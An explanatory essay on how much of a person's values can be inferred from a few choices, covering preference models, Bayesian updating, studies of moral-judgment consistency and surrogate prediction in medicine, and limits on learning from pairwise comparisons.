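# How much of a person's values can be inferred from a handful of examples

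## What does it mean to infer someone's values from a few choices?

Inferring someone's values from their choices means working out which lasting concerns would explain what they picked. Economists and survey researchers have worked on versions of this problem for decades. More recently, it has become a practical problem for developers of AI assistants, who want a system to suit each user after only a few examples of what that user likes. Much of this is hard because there are so few choices to go on. Some difficulty would remain however many there were, because a choice, a preference and a value are different things, and good evidence about one can be poor evidence about another.

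### Choices, preferences and values

A choice is an action, while a preference is a person's ranking of one option over another in a given situation. *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". An example from the same entry shows how a choice can mislead an observer about a preference. Erna, a dinner guest, can have the last apple in the fruit basket for dessert, or nothing. She takes nothing out of politeness, but would have taken the apple if the basket had also held an orange. Someone who saw only her actual choice might wrongly conclude that she does not care for apples, when she preferred taking nothing to taking the last piece of fruit.

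Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A student who picks a degree course is guessing where it leads, and with a different guess might have picked another course while wanting the same things. This is the usual reply to some economists' wish to define preferences through choices and leave mental states out, as Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. The reply seems right for inferring values, since the aim is to explain choices that nobody has observed yet.

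A value is a lasting concern, such as fairness or security, that explains many of a person's preferences. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He lists ten broad values, and Erna's refusal fits several. She might have left the apple out of politeness, which Schwartz places under conformity, so that another guest could have it, which is benevolence, or because she was keeping a religious fast, which is tradition. Seeing her take the apple when there was also an orange would rule out the fast but not the other two explanations.

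Schwartz gives the example of a person who names "protecting freedom of speech" as the most important goal for their country. That person is probably tolerant, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. He calls it "hazardous" to infer value priorities from answers to specific questions, and thinks that doing so takes many questions across many areas of life and may still not reveal a clear pattern. Schwartz had some reason to press the point, because he was arguing for his own questionnaire, which asks about values more directly, but the free-speech example holds regardless.

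### Utility and the Bradley–Terry model

To calculate with preferences, we need to express them as numbers. A utility function does this by assigning each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The numbers need not measure pleasure or anything else in the person's head. This works only if the person can rank any two options and the rankings do not run in a circle. Real people sometimes fail to meet both conditions.

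The most common form is a weighted sum. Describe each option x by its features x₁, x₂ and so on, and give the person a weight for each feature:

U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, a weighted sum of features, for a task in which an assistant recommends flights. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. Each simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of the four, which makes at most 625 possible users. Suppose a user has −1 on price, −0.5 on duration and 0 on the rest, with price and duration scaled from 0 to 1. A cheap, slow flight (price 0.2, duration 0.8) has a utility of −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6, and a more expensive, faster one (price 0.6, duration 0.2) has −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7, so the user narrowly prefers the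 cheap flight. If the weights on price and duration were swapped, the user would prefer the fast flight, which would have a utility of −0.5 compared with −0.9 for the cheap one.

The weights are the closest thing to values in this model, but they are only a rough match. A person might give price a heavy weight because they are thrifty or because they have little money, and that weight may not carry over to their choice of restaurant. Adding the terms also assumes that each feature counts independently of the others.

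People do not always pick the option with the higher utility, so the sum needs a companion that turns utilities into probabilities. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It applies to a comparison, meaning one observation in which a person picks one of two options:

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

If two options have equal utility, the chance that the person chooses option A is 0.50. If A's utility is higher by 1, the chance rises to 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, to 0.95. The formula uses only the difference in utility, so adding 10 to every option's utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out, comparisons can therefore never determine the absolute level of anyone's utility.

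Under this model, people choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger. Someone who mildly prefers A to B will still pick B fairly often, while someone who strongly prefers A hardly ever will. An analyst who saw one person make the same comparison many times could estimate how strongly they prefer A. A single choice is unreliable evidence of which option the person prefers, and almost no evidence of how strongly they prefer it.

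### Prior and posterior

Suppose that 80% of an assistant's users want brief answers and 20% want detailed ones. When offered one answer of each kind, each user picks the kind they want 80% of the time, which corresponds to a utility advantage of about 1.39 in a Bradley–Terry model. Users pick the other kind 20% of the time because of haste, odd questions or badly written answers.

Before a new user has chosen anything, the best available estimate of the chance that they want detail is 0.20, the share of the population that wants it. Statisticians call this the prior, meaning what one believes about a person before they have answered anything, usually based on data about other people.

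Now the user picks a detailed answer. Out of 100 new users, 20 want detail, and 16 of those would make this pick. The other 80 want brevity, but 16 of them would also make it, by mistake. So 16 of the 32 users who pick the detailed answer want detail, and the probability that this user wants detail rises from 0.20 to 0.50, which is called the posterior. In general, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each possibility by the probability of the observed choice under that possibility, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one.

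The posterior after each choice becomes the prior for the next. If the user picks the detailed option a second time, the calculation gives 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 for a user who wants detail and 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 for one who wants brevity, so the probability that the user wants detail is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. A third detailed pick gives 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, which raises the probability to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94.

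| Detailed answers picked, with no brief ones | Chance that the user wants detail | Chance that the next pick is detailed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The last column allows for slips. After two picks, for instance, it is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68.

The pattern is quicker to see in odds. The prior odds that the user prefers detail are 1 to 4, and each detailed pick multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, so three in a row bring them to 1 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 16 to 1. A brief pick divides the odds by 4, so one pick of each kind, in either order, returns them to the prior. The ideal assistant in the flight task of Tsvilodub and colleagues updates the same way over five rounds, with a few hundred possible users instead of two.

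Much of this speed comes from assuming that there are only two kinds of user, that nobody changes kind, and that each slip is independent of the last. If a user picks the detailed option three times in one afternoon while asking about the same tax form, those choices are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the form may explain all three.

### Three different goals

How much data is enough depends on what the inference is for. An observer may want to predict a person's next choice, recover the utility function behind their choices, or act well on their behalf.

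Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, distinguish recovering a utility function from finding a stand-in that reproduces its decisions in most cases. They show a comparison from a kidney allocation study. Patient A has waited five years and has three elderly dependents, while patient B has waited one year and has none. A rule that counts only waiting time picks A, and so does a rule that counts only dependents. Either rule is good enough for prediction as long as both features keep favoring the same patient. To recover the utility function, an observer has to find cases where the features favor different patients.

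In the brief-or-detailed example, three picks bring the predicted probability of the next one to 0.76, and more data can't raise it above 0.80 because the user goes against their own preference 20% of the time. Inferring the utility function would take far more picks. The example assumed the 80% rate, but an observer who had to estimate it for one person would learn little from three detailed picks in a row. A user who picks detail 70% of the time produces such a run in 34% of cases, and a user who picks it 90% of the time does so in 73%.

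Acting well can require less than either, because the assistant only has to choose which answer to send. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the second detailed pick is enough to decide, and the third changes the estimate but not the answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues make the general point that different beliefs about a user can lead to the same probabilities over options, and different probabilities can lead to the same best action.

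Acting well for someone also requires more than knowing what they choose. People's choices reflect their manners, their commitments and their concern for others, as well as wishes they would drop if they knew more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that one cannot tie preference strongly to both welfare and choice. A user who always picks the brief answer about their medication may be badly served by it, and observing the same choice a hundred more times would not reveal this.

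### Measures of success

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Tsvilodub and colleagues judge predictions against two reference points: the user's true choice, and the recommendation an ideal Bayesian reasoner would make from the same evidence. Even the ideal reasoner misses some true choices when it has seen only a few rounds, so comparing a model with it separates poor inference from weak evidence. In their tests, a small language model trained to imitate the ideal reasoner matched its recommendation 84% of the time. The same model trained on users' true choices reached 69%, and guessing among the three flights would give 33%.

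Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often its predictions are right. If a system is 80% confident that each user who has picked two detailed answers wants detail, then about 80% of those users should want detail. A system can be accurate but badly calibrated, for instance if it is 99% confident in predictions that are right 80% of the time.

The loss from a wrong action measures how bad each mistake is. Suppose that sending a brief answer to someone who needed detail is five times as bad as sending a long answer to someone who wanted brevity, perhaps because the reader misses a warning. A detailed answer is the better choice whenever the chance that the user wants one exceeds one in six. The prior of 0.20 is already above that, so the assistant should send detailed answers to users it knows nothing about, even though most of them would prefer brief ones.

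The remaining measure, improvement over predicting the average person, is probably the easiest to forget. In the example, 68% of all picks are brief (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20), so a program that always answers "brief" is right 68% of the time without learning anything about individual users. A program that knew what every user truly wanted would be right 80% of the time. Knowledge about individuals can therefore add at most 12 points, and a reported accuracy of 70% would reflect only 2 of those points. With real survey data, the baseline is the item mean, the average answer to a question. This baseline is hard to beat, and in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) it scored higher than language models that were answering as particular people.

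### How pooled training produces one average taste

Developers of AI assistants have mostly not tried to model individuals. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a language model on answers that people have written. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with one utility function for everybody, so it doesn't take into account who made each comparison. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that this treats every comparison as though it came from the same preferences.

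When this procedure is applied to the brief-or-detailed population, the pooled comparisons favour brief answers by 68 to 32, and the single utility gap that best fits this split is about 0.75 in favour of brevity. No user has that gap, since four fifths of them have a gap of 1.39 in favour of brevity and the rest have a gap of 1.39 in favour of detail. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person a reward model describes a "mythical user". The last stage of training then makes matters worse for the minority, because without the drift penalty, an assistant that maximizes the score would give brief answers every time instead of 68% of the time.

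An average taste need not serve people well on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled training ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, regardless of how much is at stake for each voter. In their example, most users of a college-admissions assistant come from richer families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If leaving the information out raises utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and lowers it by 1 for the other 20%, leaving it out wins the vote but lowers average utility by 0.12. Gölz and colleagues show that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee the best average outcome, whatever voting rule it uses.

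*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the simplest case of how much utility is lost when a policy treats all users as having the same taste. Two equally common types of user prefer opposite responses, and each gets utility 1 from its favourite and 0 from the other. Any policy that ignores type achieves an average of 1/2, while a policy that gives each type its favourite achieves 1. By the same scoring, giving everyone brief answers would achieve 0.8 in the brief-or-detailed population. Knowing each user's preference could add at most 0.2, all of it for the people who want detail.

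## How consistent are people's own answers, and how well do others predict them?

The brief-or-detailed example assumed that users go against their own preference 20% of the time. Researchers can measure the real rate by asking the same people the same question more than once. As in the example, that rate limits how accurate any prediction can be.

### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 of these comparisons in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six comparisons in every session, but shuffled the list of features and randomly swapped the patients left to right so that participants would be less likely to recognize the repeats. Nearly everyone picked the same patient in three easy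 comparisons, while the other three were hard. In one hard comparison, patient B would gain 20 years of life and patient A would gain 10, but A had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. Answers split 53 to 47.

The researchers measured consistency by how often a person's answer to a repeated comparison matched the one they gave most often. In the larger of their two studies, the 52 participants averaged above 99% on easy comparisons and 86–88% on hard ones, and only 5 gave the same answers throughout. In the smaller study, where 19 people compared simpler patients, consistency on the hard comparisons was 90–95%.

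These figures understate how often two answers from the same person differ, because either answer can depart from the person's usual one. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will contradict themselves in 24% of pairs of answers (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The average for the hardest comparisons is lower, at about 20%, because some participants were much more consistent than others.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. Participants had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in the 53–47 case. People wavered most when their other answers implied they gave the two patients similar priority. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. In that model, an 86% rate corresponds to a utility advantage of about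 1.8.

A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates. Over three to five sessions, 404 people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and did so more often when more features pulled in opposite directions. Of the 1,410 people who took part, only these 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, so people in general may be less consistent.

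Choosing between kidney patients is an unfamiliar task, but people also change their answers to well-known moral dilemmas. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate on a seven-point scale whether someone should act in six dilemmas where one person's death would save five others, and asked again 6–8 days later. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma).

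In the kidney data, the questions that distinguish people from one another are also the ones each person answers less consistently. Suppose a machine is given five of one person's choices. If all five are as hard as the hardest kidney comparisons, there is a 53% chance (1 − 0.86⁵) that at least one goes against the person's usual answer. If all five are easy, the chance is only about 5%, but the choices reveal almost nothing about the individual because nearly everyone answers the same way.

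Even a model fitted to 60 answers captures a person's values imprecisely. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise. The researchers also simulated participants who followed a fixed rule, and models of two sessions from the same simulated participant agreed on only 89% of pairs. So roughly half of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the limits of fitting a model to 60 answers, and the rest comes from the person's own inconsistency.

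### Do people have a preference before someone asks?

One explanation for these results is that people often have no settled preference and construct one as they answer, from whatever considerations come to mind. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of decisions about kidney transplants, describes people doing something like this aloud. Two participants changed their view of whether a patient's dependents matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another changed their mind about the patient's expected working hours midway through a comparison and began to treat them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant.

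The way a question is asked can change which preference people express, which shouldn't happen if the preference existed before the question. Consumer research has long found that a shopper may choose one product over another when they are side by side, yet put a higher price on the other one. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found the same kind of reversal in moral judgment across six studies with 719 participants. Which of two actions people ranked as more moral could depend on how they evaluated the actions and what form their answer took. An assistant might therefore infer different preferences from five thumbs-up ratings than from five side-by-side choices by the same user.

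The usual reply is that people's values are fairly stable and only their individual answers are noisy. The kidney results partly support this, since people changed their answers mainly on close calls, as they would if they weighed the factors consistently but made some random errors. Random error is easy to remove by asking the same question several times. If the errors are independent, the majority of five answers to one hard kidney question will match the person's usual answer 98% of the time.

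Unsteady single answers don't seem to be the whole problem, because a questionnaire that averages over many statements was at best a little steadier than individual dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected the evidence for this questionnaire, which scores people on five moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty. The correlations between people's first and second scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's own dilemmas had an average correlation of 0.66. Most of the changes don't look like progress either. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that people's changes of judgment were hard to explain as changes of mind for a reason.

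Each view is probably right about some people. Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on how often they repeated an answer and on how well models of their different sessions agreed. The 147 people who were steady on both measures relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unsteady on both kept using many features and changed the weight they gave to each one. The error rate of models trained on one person's answers was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group, and for that group it generally rose over time.

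An AI system can't tell from choices alone which changes in a person's answers it should follow. Someone who comes to rely on one or two features may have worked out what matters to them, or may just be tired. Keswani and colleagues had at least 180 answers per person and still could not tell which had happened, and they concluded that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. With only five choices, a system can't even estimate how consistent the person's answers are unless one of the questions is a repeat.

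### How well relatives and partners predict

Relatives and partners have seen a person make far more than five choices, so their accuracy is a useful benchmark for predictions based on only a few. Most of the good data come from medicine. When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia and has left no instructions, doctors in many places ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Researchers test how well relatives do this by asking a patient what they would want in a hypothetical scenario, such as a coma with little hope of recovery, and asking the relative to predict the answer.

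Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarized 16 studies of how well surrogates (the people who decide for patients) predict patients' treatment choices. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin assigned by default, and several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

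The fair baseline is again the most common answer, and Shalowitz and colleagues built a crude version of it from national opinion surveys. Their rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. The rule uses only the prognosis, with no other information about the patient. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

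*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, shows that surrogates can often predict patients' answers correctly while knowing little about their individual preferences. The surrogates' predictions matched the patients' answers 76.5% of the time. Yet kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was between −0.02 and 0.18 in the four scenarios. The published counts for 200 pairs can be used to calculate how often always guessing the more common answer would have been correct.

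| Choice in the scenario | Surrogates right | Always guessing the common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard randomized trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

In all three cases, the surrogates would have done better to ignore what they knew about the patient and guess the most common answer. This guess benefits from hindsight about which answer is most common, but that would not have been hard to predict in the first two scenarios. Language models face the same problem with the item mean. The surrogates' results suggest that people who know someone well tend to predict too many departures from the norm, or the wrong ones.

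Surrogates sometimes get a patient's wishes wrong because the patient has changed their mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, which found that most patients' end-of-life preferences stay the same over time, but about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably.

The evidence is mixed on whether conversation makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review in which median agreement was 71%, includes two small studies with different results. In one, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values with a researcher.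 The content of the conversation may matter more than whether one took place, but these studies are too small to show it.

People also overestimate how well they know their partners' wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared what 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over believed about their partner's end-of-life wishes with what the partner reported. More than 80% felt they knew these wishes "rather" or "very" well, but the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81% depending on the question.

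The scoring was strict because most questions required matching the partner's answer on a four-point scale of importance. When "very important" and "important" counted as the same answer, respondents averaged 8.6 out of 11. Much of that score again comes from giving the common answer. For example, more than 90% of people rated being able to communicate as important. Still, people who felt surer were right more often. In the terms of the previous section, partners' confidence is somewhat informative about their accuracy but poorly calibrated.

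### Statistical predictors for patients

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, an algorithm that would estimate what a patient wants from the wishes of people of similar age, sex, religion and so on. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first one based on machine learning, which used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants. According to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, it predicted wishes about treatment after cardiac arrest at least as well as relatives did. Its best accuracy was 70.6%, close to the 68% in the older studies of surrogates.

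Critics of the idea argue that accuracy is not enough, because respecting a patient means deciding for the patient's own reasons, and those don't include the preferences of other people of the same age and religion. To meet this objection, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes the P4, a language model with extra training on material from the individual patient, such as emails, medical records, and answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. In the paper's example, a 26-year-old woman is in a vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population-based predictor might show that most women like her would refuse tube feeding, while a P4 might pick up signs in her own writing that she would accept it.

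Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient's records contain evidence of what they wanted, the family and doctors should read that evidence directly. If the records contain no such evidence, the model has to rely on patterns from other people. She instead proposes a search tool that would retrieve the patient's own statements word for word, with their date and context.

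The dilemma seems overstated, because evidence comes in degrees. A patient who twice refused surgery has not said what they would want after a stroke, but the refusals change the odds, as two detailed picks did in the brief-or-detailed example. Statistical models are designed to combine weak evidence about an individual with a prior, while a relative who reads the same records has to do it by intuition. Marchegiani's warning that a P4's output can mislead is more convincing. The output would sound like the patient whether it was based on fifty relevant emails or none, and the family could not easily tell which. An assistant that had seen only five of a user's choices could mislead in the same way if it spoke as though it knew the user well.

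Funer and Hempeler (2026) argue in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that even a perfect prediction would only provide evidence of a patient's preferences. A patient who writes an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments they would accept, is also making a decision. Funer and Hempeler would therefore put at least as much effort into helping people write directives as into predicting the wishes of those who have not.

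Replying to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of a patient who can no longer express them. They propose testing predictors on people who can still answer, as researchers already do when they test relatives' predictions. This is a fair way to compare predictors with relatives, though in both cases people's answers to hypothetical questions shift. Nobody has yet built and tested a full P4, so we don't know whether personal data would improve on the population-based version.

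### Reading motives from choices

People often infer motives from very few choices. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, used a simple game to study how. One player chooses between two options, each of which gives points to that player and to a second player, who has no say. An observer watches and then predicts the first player's next choice.

In the first experiment, 83 people watched four computer-controlled characters. The utilitarian character maximized the two players' combined points, the selfish one maximized its own points, the competitive one maximized its lead over the other player, and the masochistic one minimized its own points. The table shows six of the eight kinds of choice the characters could make.

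| What the chosen option gives, relative to the rejected one | Characters that would choose it |
|---|---|
| Chooser +4, other player +2 | Utilitarian, selfish, competitive |
| Chooser +4, other player −2 | Utilitarian, selfish, competitive |
| Chooser +2, other player +4 | Utilitarian, selfish |
| Chooser +2, other player −4 | Selfish, competitive |
| Chooser −2, other player +4 | Utilitarian, masochistic |
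| Chooser −2, other player −4 | Competitive, masochistic |

Every choice in the table fits at least two motives. The remaining two kinds of choice, in which the chooser gives up 4 points, immediately identify the masochistic character, but few real people behave like that.

Stanley and colleagues modeled the observer as a Bayesian with a prior over how much weight the chooser puts on their own points, the other player's points and the gap between the two. This model matched people's predictions better than the non-Bayesian alternatives did. It also outperformed more than 15,000 models in which observers sort others into a fixed set of types. People seem to place others on a continuous scale from selfish to generous.

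In a second experiment, people played with one another. Most choosers put some weight on a stranger's points but about nine times as much on their own. Observers expected this degree of selfishness from the start, but they also expected choosers to mind being behind more than being ahead, when choosers actually minded being ahead more. After a handful of choices, an observer's view of someone still depends heavily on the observer's prior expectations, including any that are wrong.

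Simulations suggest how fast an ideal observer could learn. Stanley and colleagues simulated 945 chooser-observer pairs, each of which played 24 rounds with random payoffs. By the end, the observers' estimates of the choosers' generosity correlated at 0.89 with the true values. The correlation was 0.93–0.95 for the most consistent choosers and 0.80–0.84 for the most erratic. These figures are optimistic for real people, because the observers knew the correct form of the utility function and had to learn only two weights.

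A machine that sees five choices has about a fifth of that evidence, but how much it learns depends heavily on which five it sees. Suppose an observer knows that the chooser is one of the four characters and always chooses in character. If the chooser takes +4 for itself both when the other player gains 2 and when they lose 2, three of the four characters still fit, and three more choices of the same two kinds would not rule out any of them. If it takes +2 for itself both when the other player gains 4 and when they lose 4, only the selfish character fits, so those two choices are enough to identify it.

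## How many comparisons are needed, and which ones?

Two well-chosen questions can reveal more about a person than five badly chosen ones, as the point-sharing game in the previous section showed. But there is a limit to what any set of answers can reveal.

### What ten answers can reveal at most

A comparison has two possible answers, so ten comparisons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. Two people who give the same ten answers look identical, so ten comparisons can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of people, even if nobody answers by mistake. In information theory, one bit is what an observer learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Ten comparisons provide at most ten bits.

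The same counting argument applies to the flight task described earlier. A simulated user picks one of three flights in each of five rounds, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns of choices but up to 625 possible users. Even an ideal reasoner will often be unable to tell several users apart after five rounds, though those users may well want the same flight next time.

Slips lower the limit a great deal. The uncertainty of an event with probability p, in bits, is

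H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An answer that matches the person's real preference 80% of the time carries at most 1 − H(0.2) = 0.28 bits. Ten such answers carry at most 2.8 bits, which is enough to distinguish about seven kinds of people.

| How often an answer matches the real preference | Most bits per answer | Kinds of people five answers can separate | Kinds of people ten answers can separate |
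|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 24 | 585 |
| 86% | 0.42 | 4 | 18 |
| 80% | 0.28 | fewer than 3 | 7 |

The 99% and 86% rows correspond to how consistently people answered the easy and hard kidney comparisons. The hard comparisons carry more information about the individual, even though people answer them less consistently and the easy ones look better in this table. When 99 people in 100 agree, learning one person's answer gives at most H(0.01) = 0.08 bits.

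Practical methods fall short of these limits. Suppose we collect ten answers, each right 80% of the time, by asking two questions five times each and taking the majority answer to each question. If the errors are independent, each majority is right 94% of the time. This method sorts people into four groups rather than seven, and puts 89% of them in the right group.

### Ranking many options

Suppose an assistant has to learn someone's complete order of preference among n options. There are n! possible orders. For ten options that is 3,628,800, so the assistant needs at least 22 comparisons. For 100 options it needs at least 525. This minimum grows roughly as n log₂ n, and standard sorting methods come close to it.

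People's tastes usually have some structure. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) assumes that each option is a point in a space with d dimensions. Dishes, for example, might differ in how spicy they are and how much meat they contain. Each person has an ideal point in the same space and prefers whichever dish is closer to it. Comparing two dishes then shows which side of the line midway between them the person's ideal point is on.

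The lines for all pairs of dishes cut the space into regions, and everyone whose ideal point lies in the same region ranks the dishes in the same order. Ten dishes in two dimensions produce only 916 regions, so the minimum number of comparisons falls from 22 to 10. For 100 dishes, it falls from 525 to 24. With n dishes in d dimensions, the number of possible rankings grows like n²ᵈ, so the number of comparisons can grow in proportion to d log n instead of n log n.

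Getting near this minimum requires questions that depend on earlier answers. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the options in random order and adds them to the ranking one at a time. Before each comparison, it checks whether the answer already follows from the earlier ones. If every ideal point that fits the answers so far is closer to dish A than to dish B, it doesn't ask about A and B. As the region of possible ideal points shrinks, fewer lines cross it, so the algorithm can infer the answers to almost all later comparisons. In simulations with 100 options and between 1 and 100 dimensions, it never needed more than twice the minimum.

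Most random comparisons are wasted, because their lines miss the region where the ideal point lies. By Jamieson and Nowak's formula, random comparisons must cover at least 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs to have an even chance of determining the exact ranking of 100 options in two dimensions. But the last pairs to be settled are ones the person is nearly indifferent between, and an approximate ranking takes far fewer comparisons. Once m randomly drawn options are in the right order, the share of all pairs still in the wrong order is roughly proportional to d/m², so doubling m cuts it to about a quarter.

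An optician can choose among millions of possible prescriptions by asking a handful of "better or worse?" questions, because the optician knows how prescriptions relate to one another. An assistant can infer a person's values with as few questions only if it knows equally well how different sets of values relate to one another.

People also make mistakes when they answer. If the mistakes are random, repeating the question removes most of them, but some people will give the same wrong answer every time. For that case, Jamieson and Nowak use indirect questions instead. To check whether someone prefers A to B, their method compares A with C and C with B for several different options C, then takes a majority vote.

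They tried this version on people's judgments of how similar 100 sounds were. For each sound, they ranked the others by their similarity to it. With a two-dimensional map, each ranking took about 700 comparisons, 14.5% of those possible, and put 31% of pairs in the wrong order. The map disagreed with people's judgments on 23% of pairs even when fitted to all the data, so most of the errors came from the map and the judgments, and a better choice of questions would not have removed them. These were judgments of similarity, not preferences, but they suggest that ranking from real answers can take far more comparisons than the theoretical minimum of 24.

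### Random questions and chosen questions

A ranking covers only the options on the list, but an assistant has to deal with options that nobody has seen yet. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) therefore studies how to learn the weights in a utility function that is a weighted sum of features. It compares learning from random questions with learning from questions the learner chooses, and distinguishes predicting a person's answers to new comparisons from recovering the weights themselves.

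If people answer without mistakes, randomly chosen comparisons are good enough for predicting their choices. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of features, and halving the prediction error rate takes about twice as many. This holds for new pairs from the same source as the old ones.

Ge and colleagues prove that recovering the weights from random questions can be impossible, even with unlimited comparisons and no mistakes in the answers. If everyone wants more of every feature, and one option in each pair is better on all of them, everyone picks that option whatever their weights. An airline that only offered a choice between a cheap, fast flight and an expensive, slow one could predict every choice without learning whether a given customer cares more about money or time.

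Slips can make a person's values harder or easier to infer. If most pairs are close to ties, the answers are nearly coin flips, and even prediction can take an impractical number of comparisons. Prediction is feasible when the pairs are well spread out and people slip as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Under that model, slips can even make the weights easier to recover, because the slip rate depends on how strong a preference is, and strength can't be inferred from perfectly consistent answers. If the pairs also vary in every direction, the estimated weights approach the true ones as comparisons are added, though halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons.

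Choosing the questions makes a large difference when the person answers every question without error. Ge and colleagues' algorithm finds one weight at a time, halving its possible range with each question. If four features have positive weights that add up to 1, there are only three weights to find. Five questions on each, 15 in total, bring the estimate within a distance of 0.05 of the true weights, and three more questions halve the error.

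When the person's answers include slips, the algorithm asks each question many times and follows the majority, which removes much of its speed advantage. As the range narrows, the questions get closer to the person's point of indifference, where the answers are least reliable. By the formula in the proof, halving an already small error takes about four times as many answers, the same as with random questions. The main remaining benefit is that the learner can't get stuck with uninformative pairs the way the airline did.

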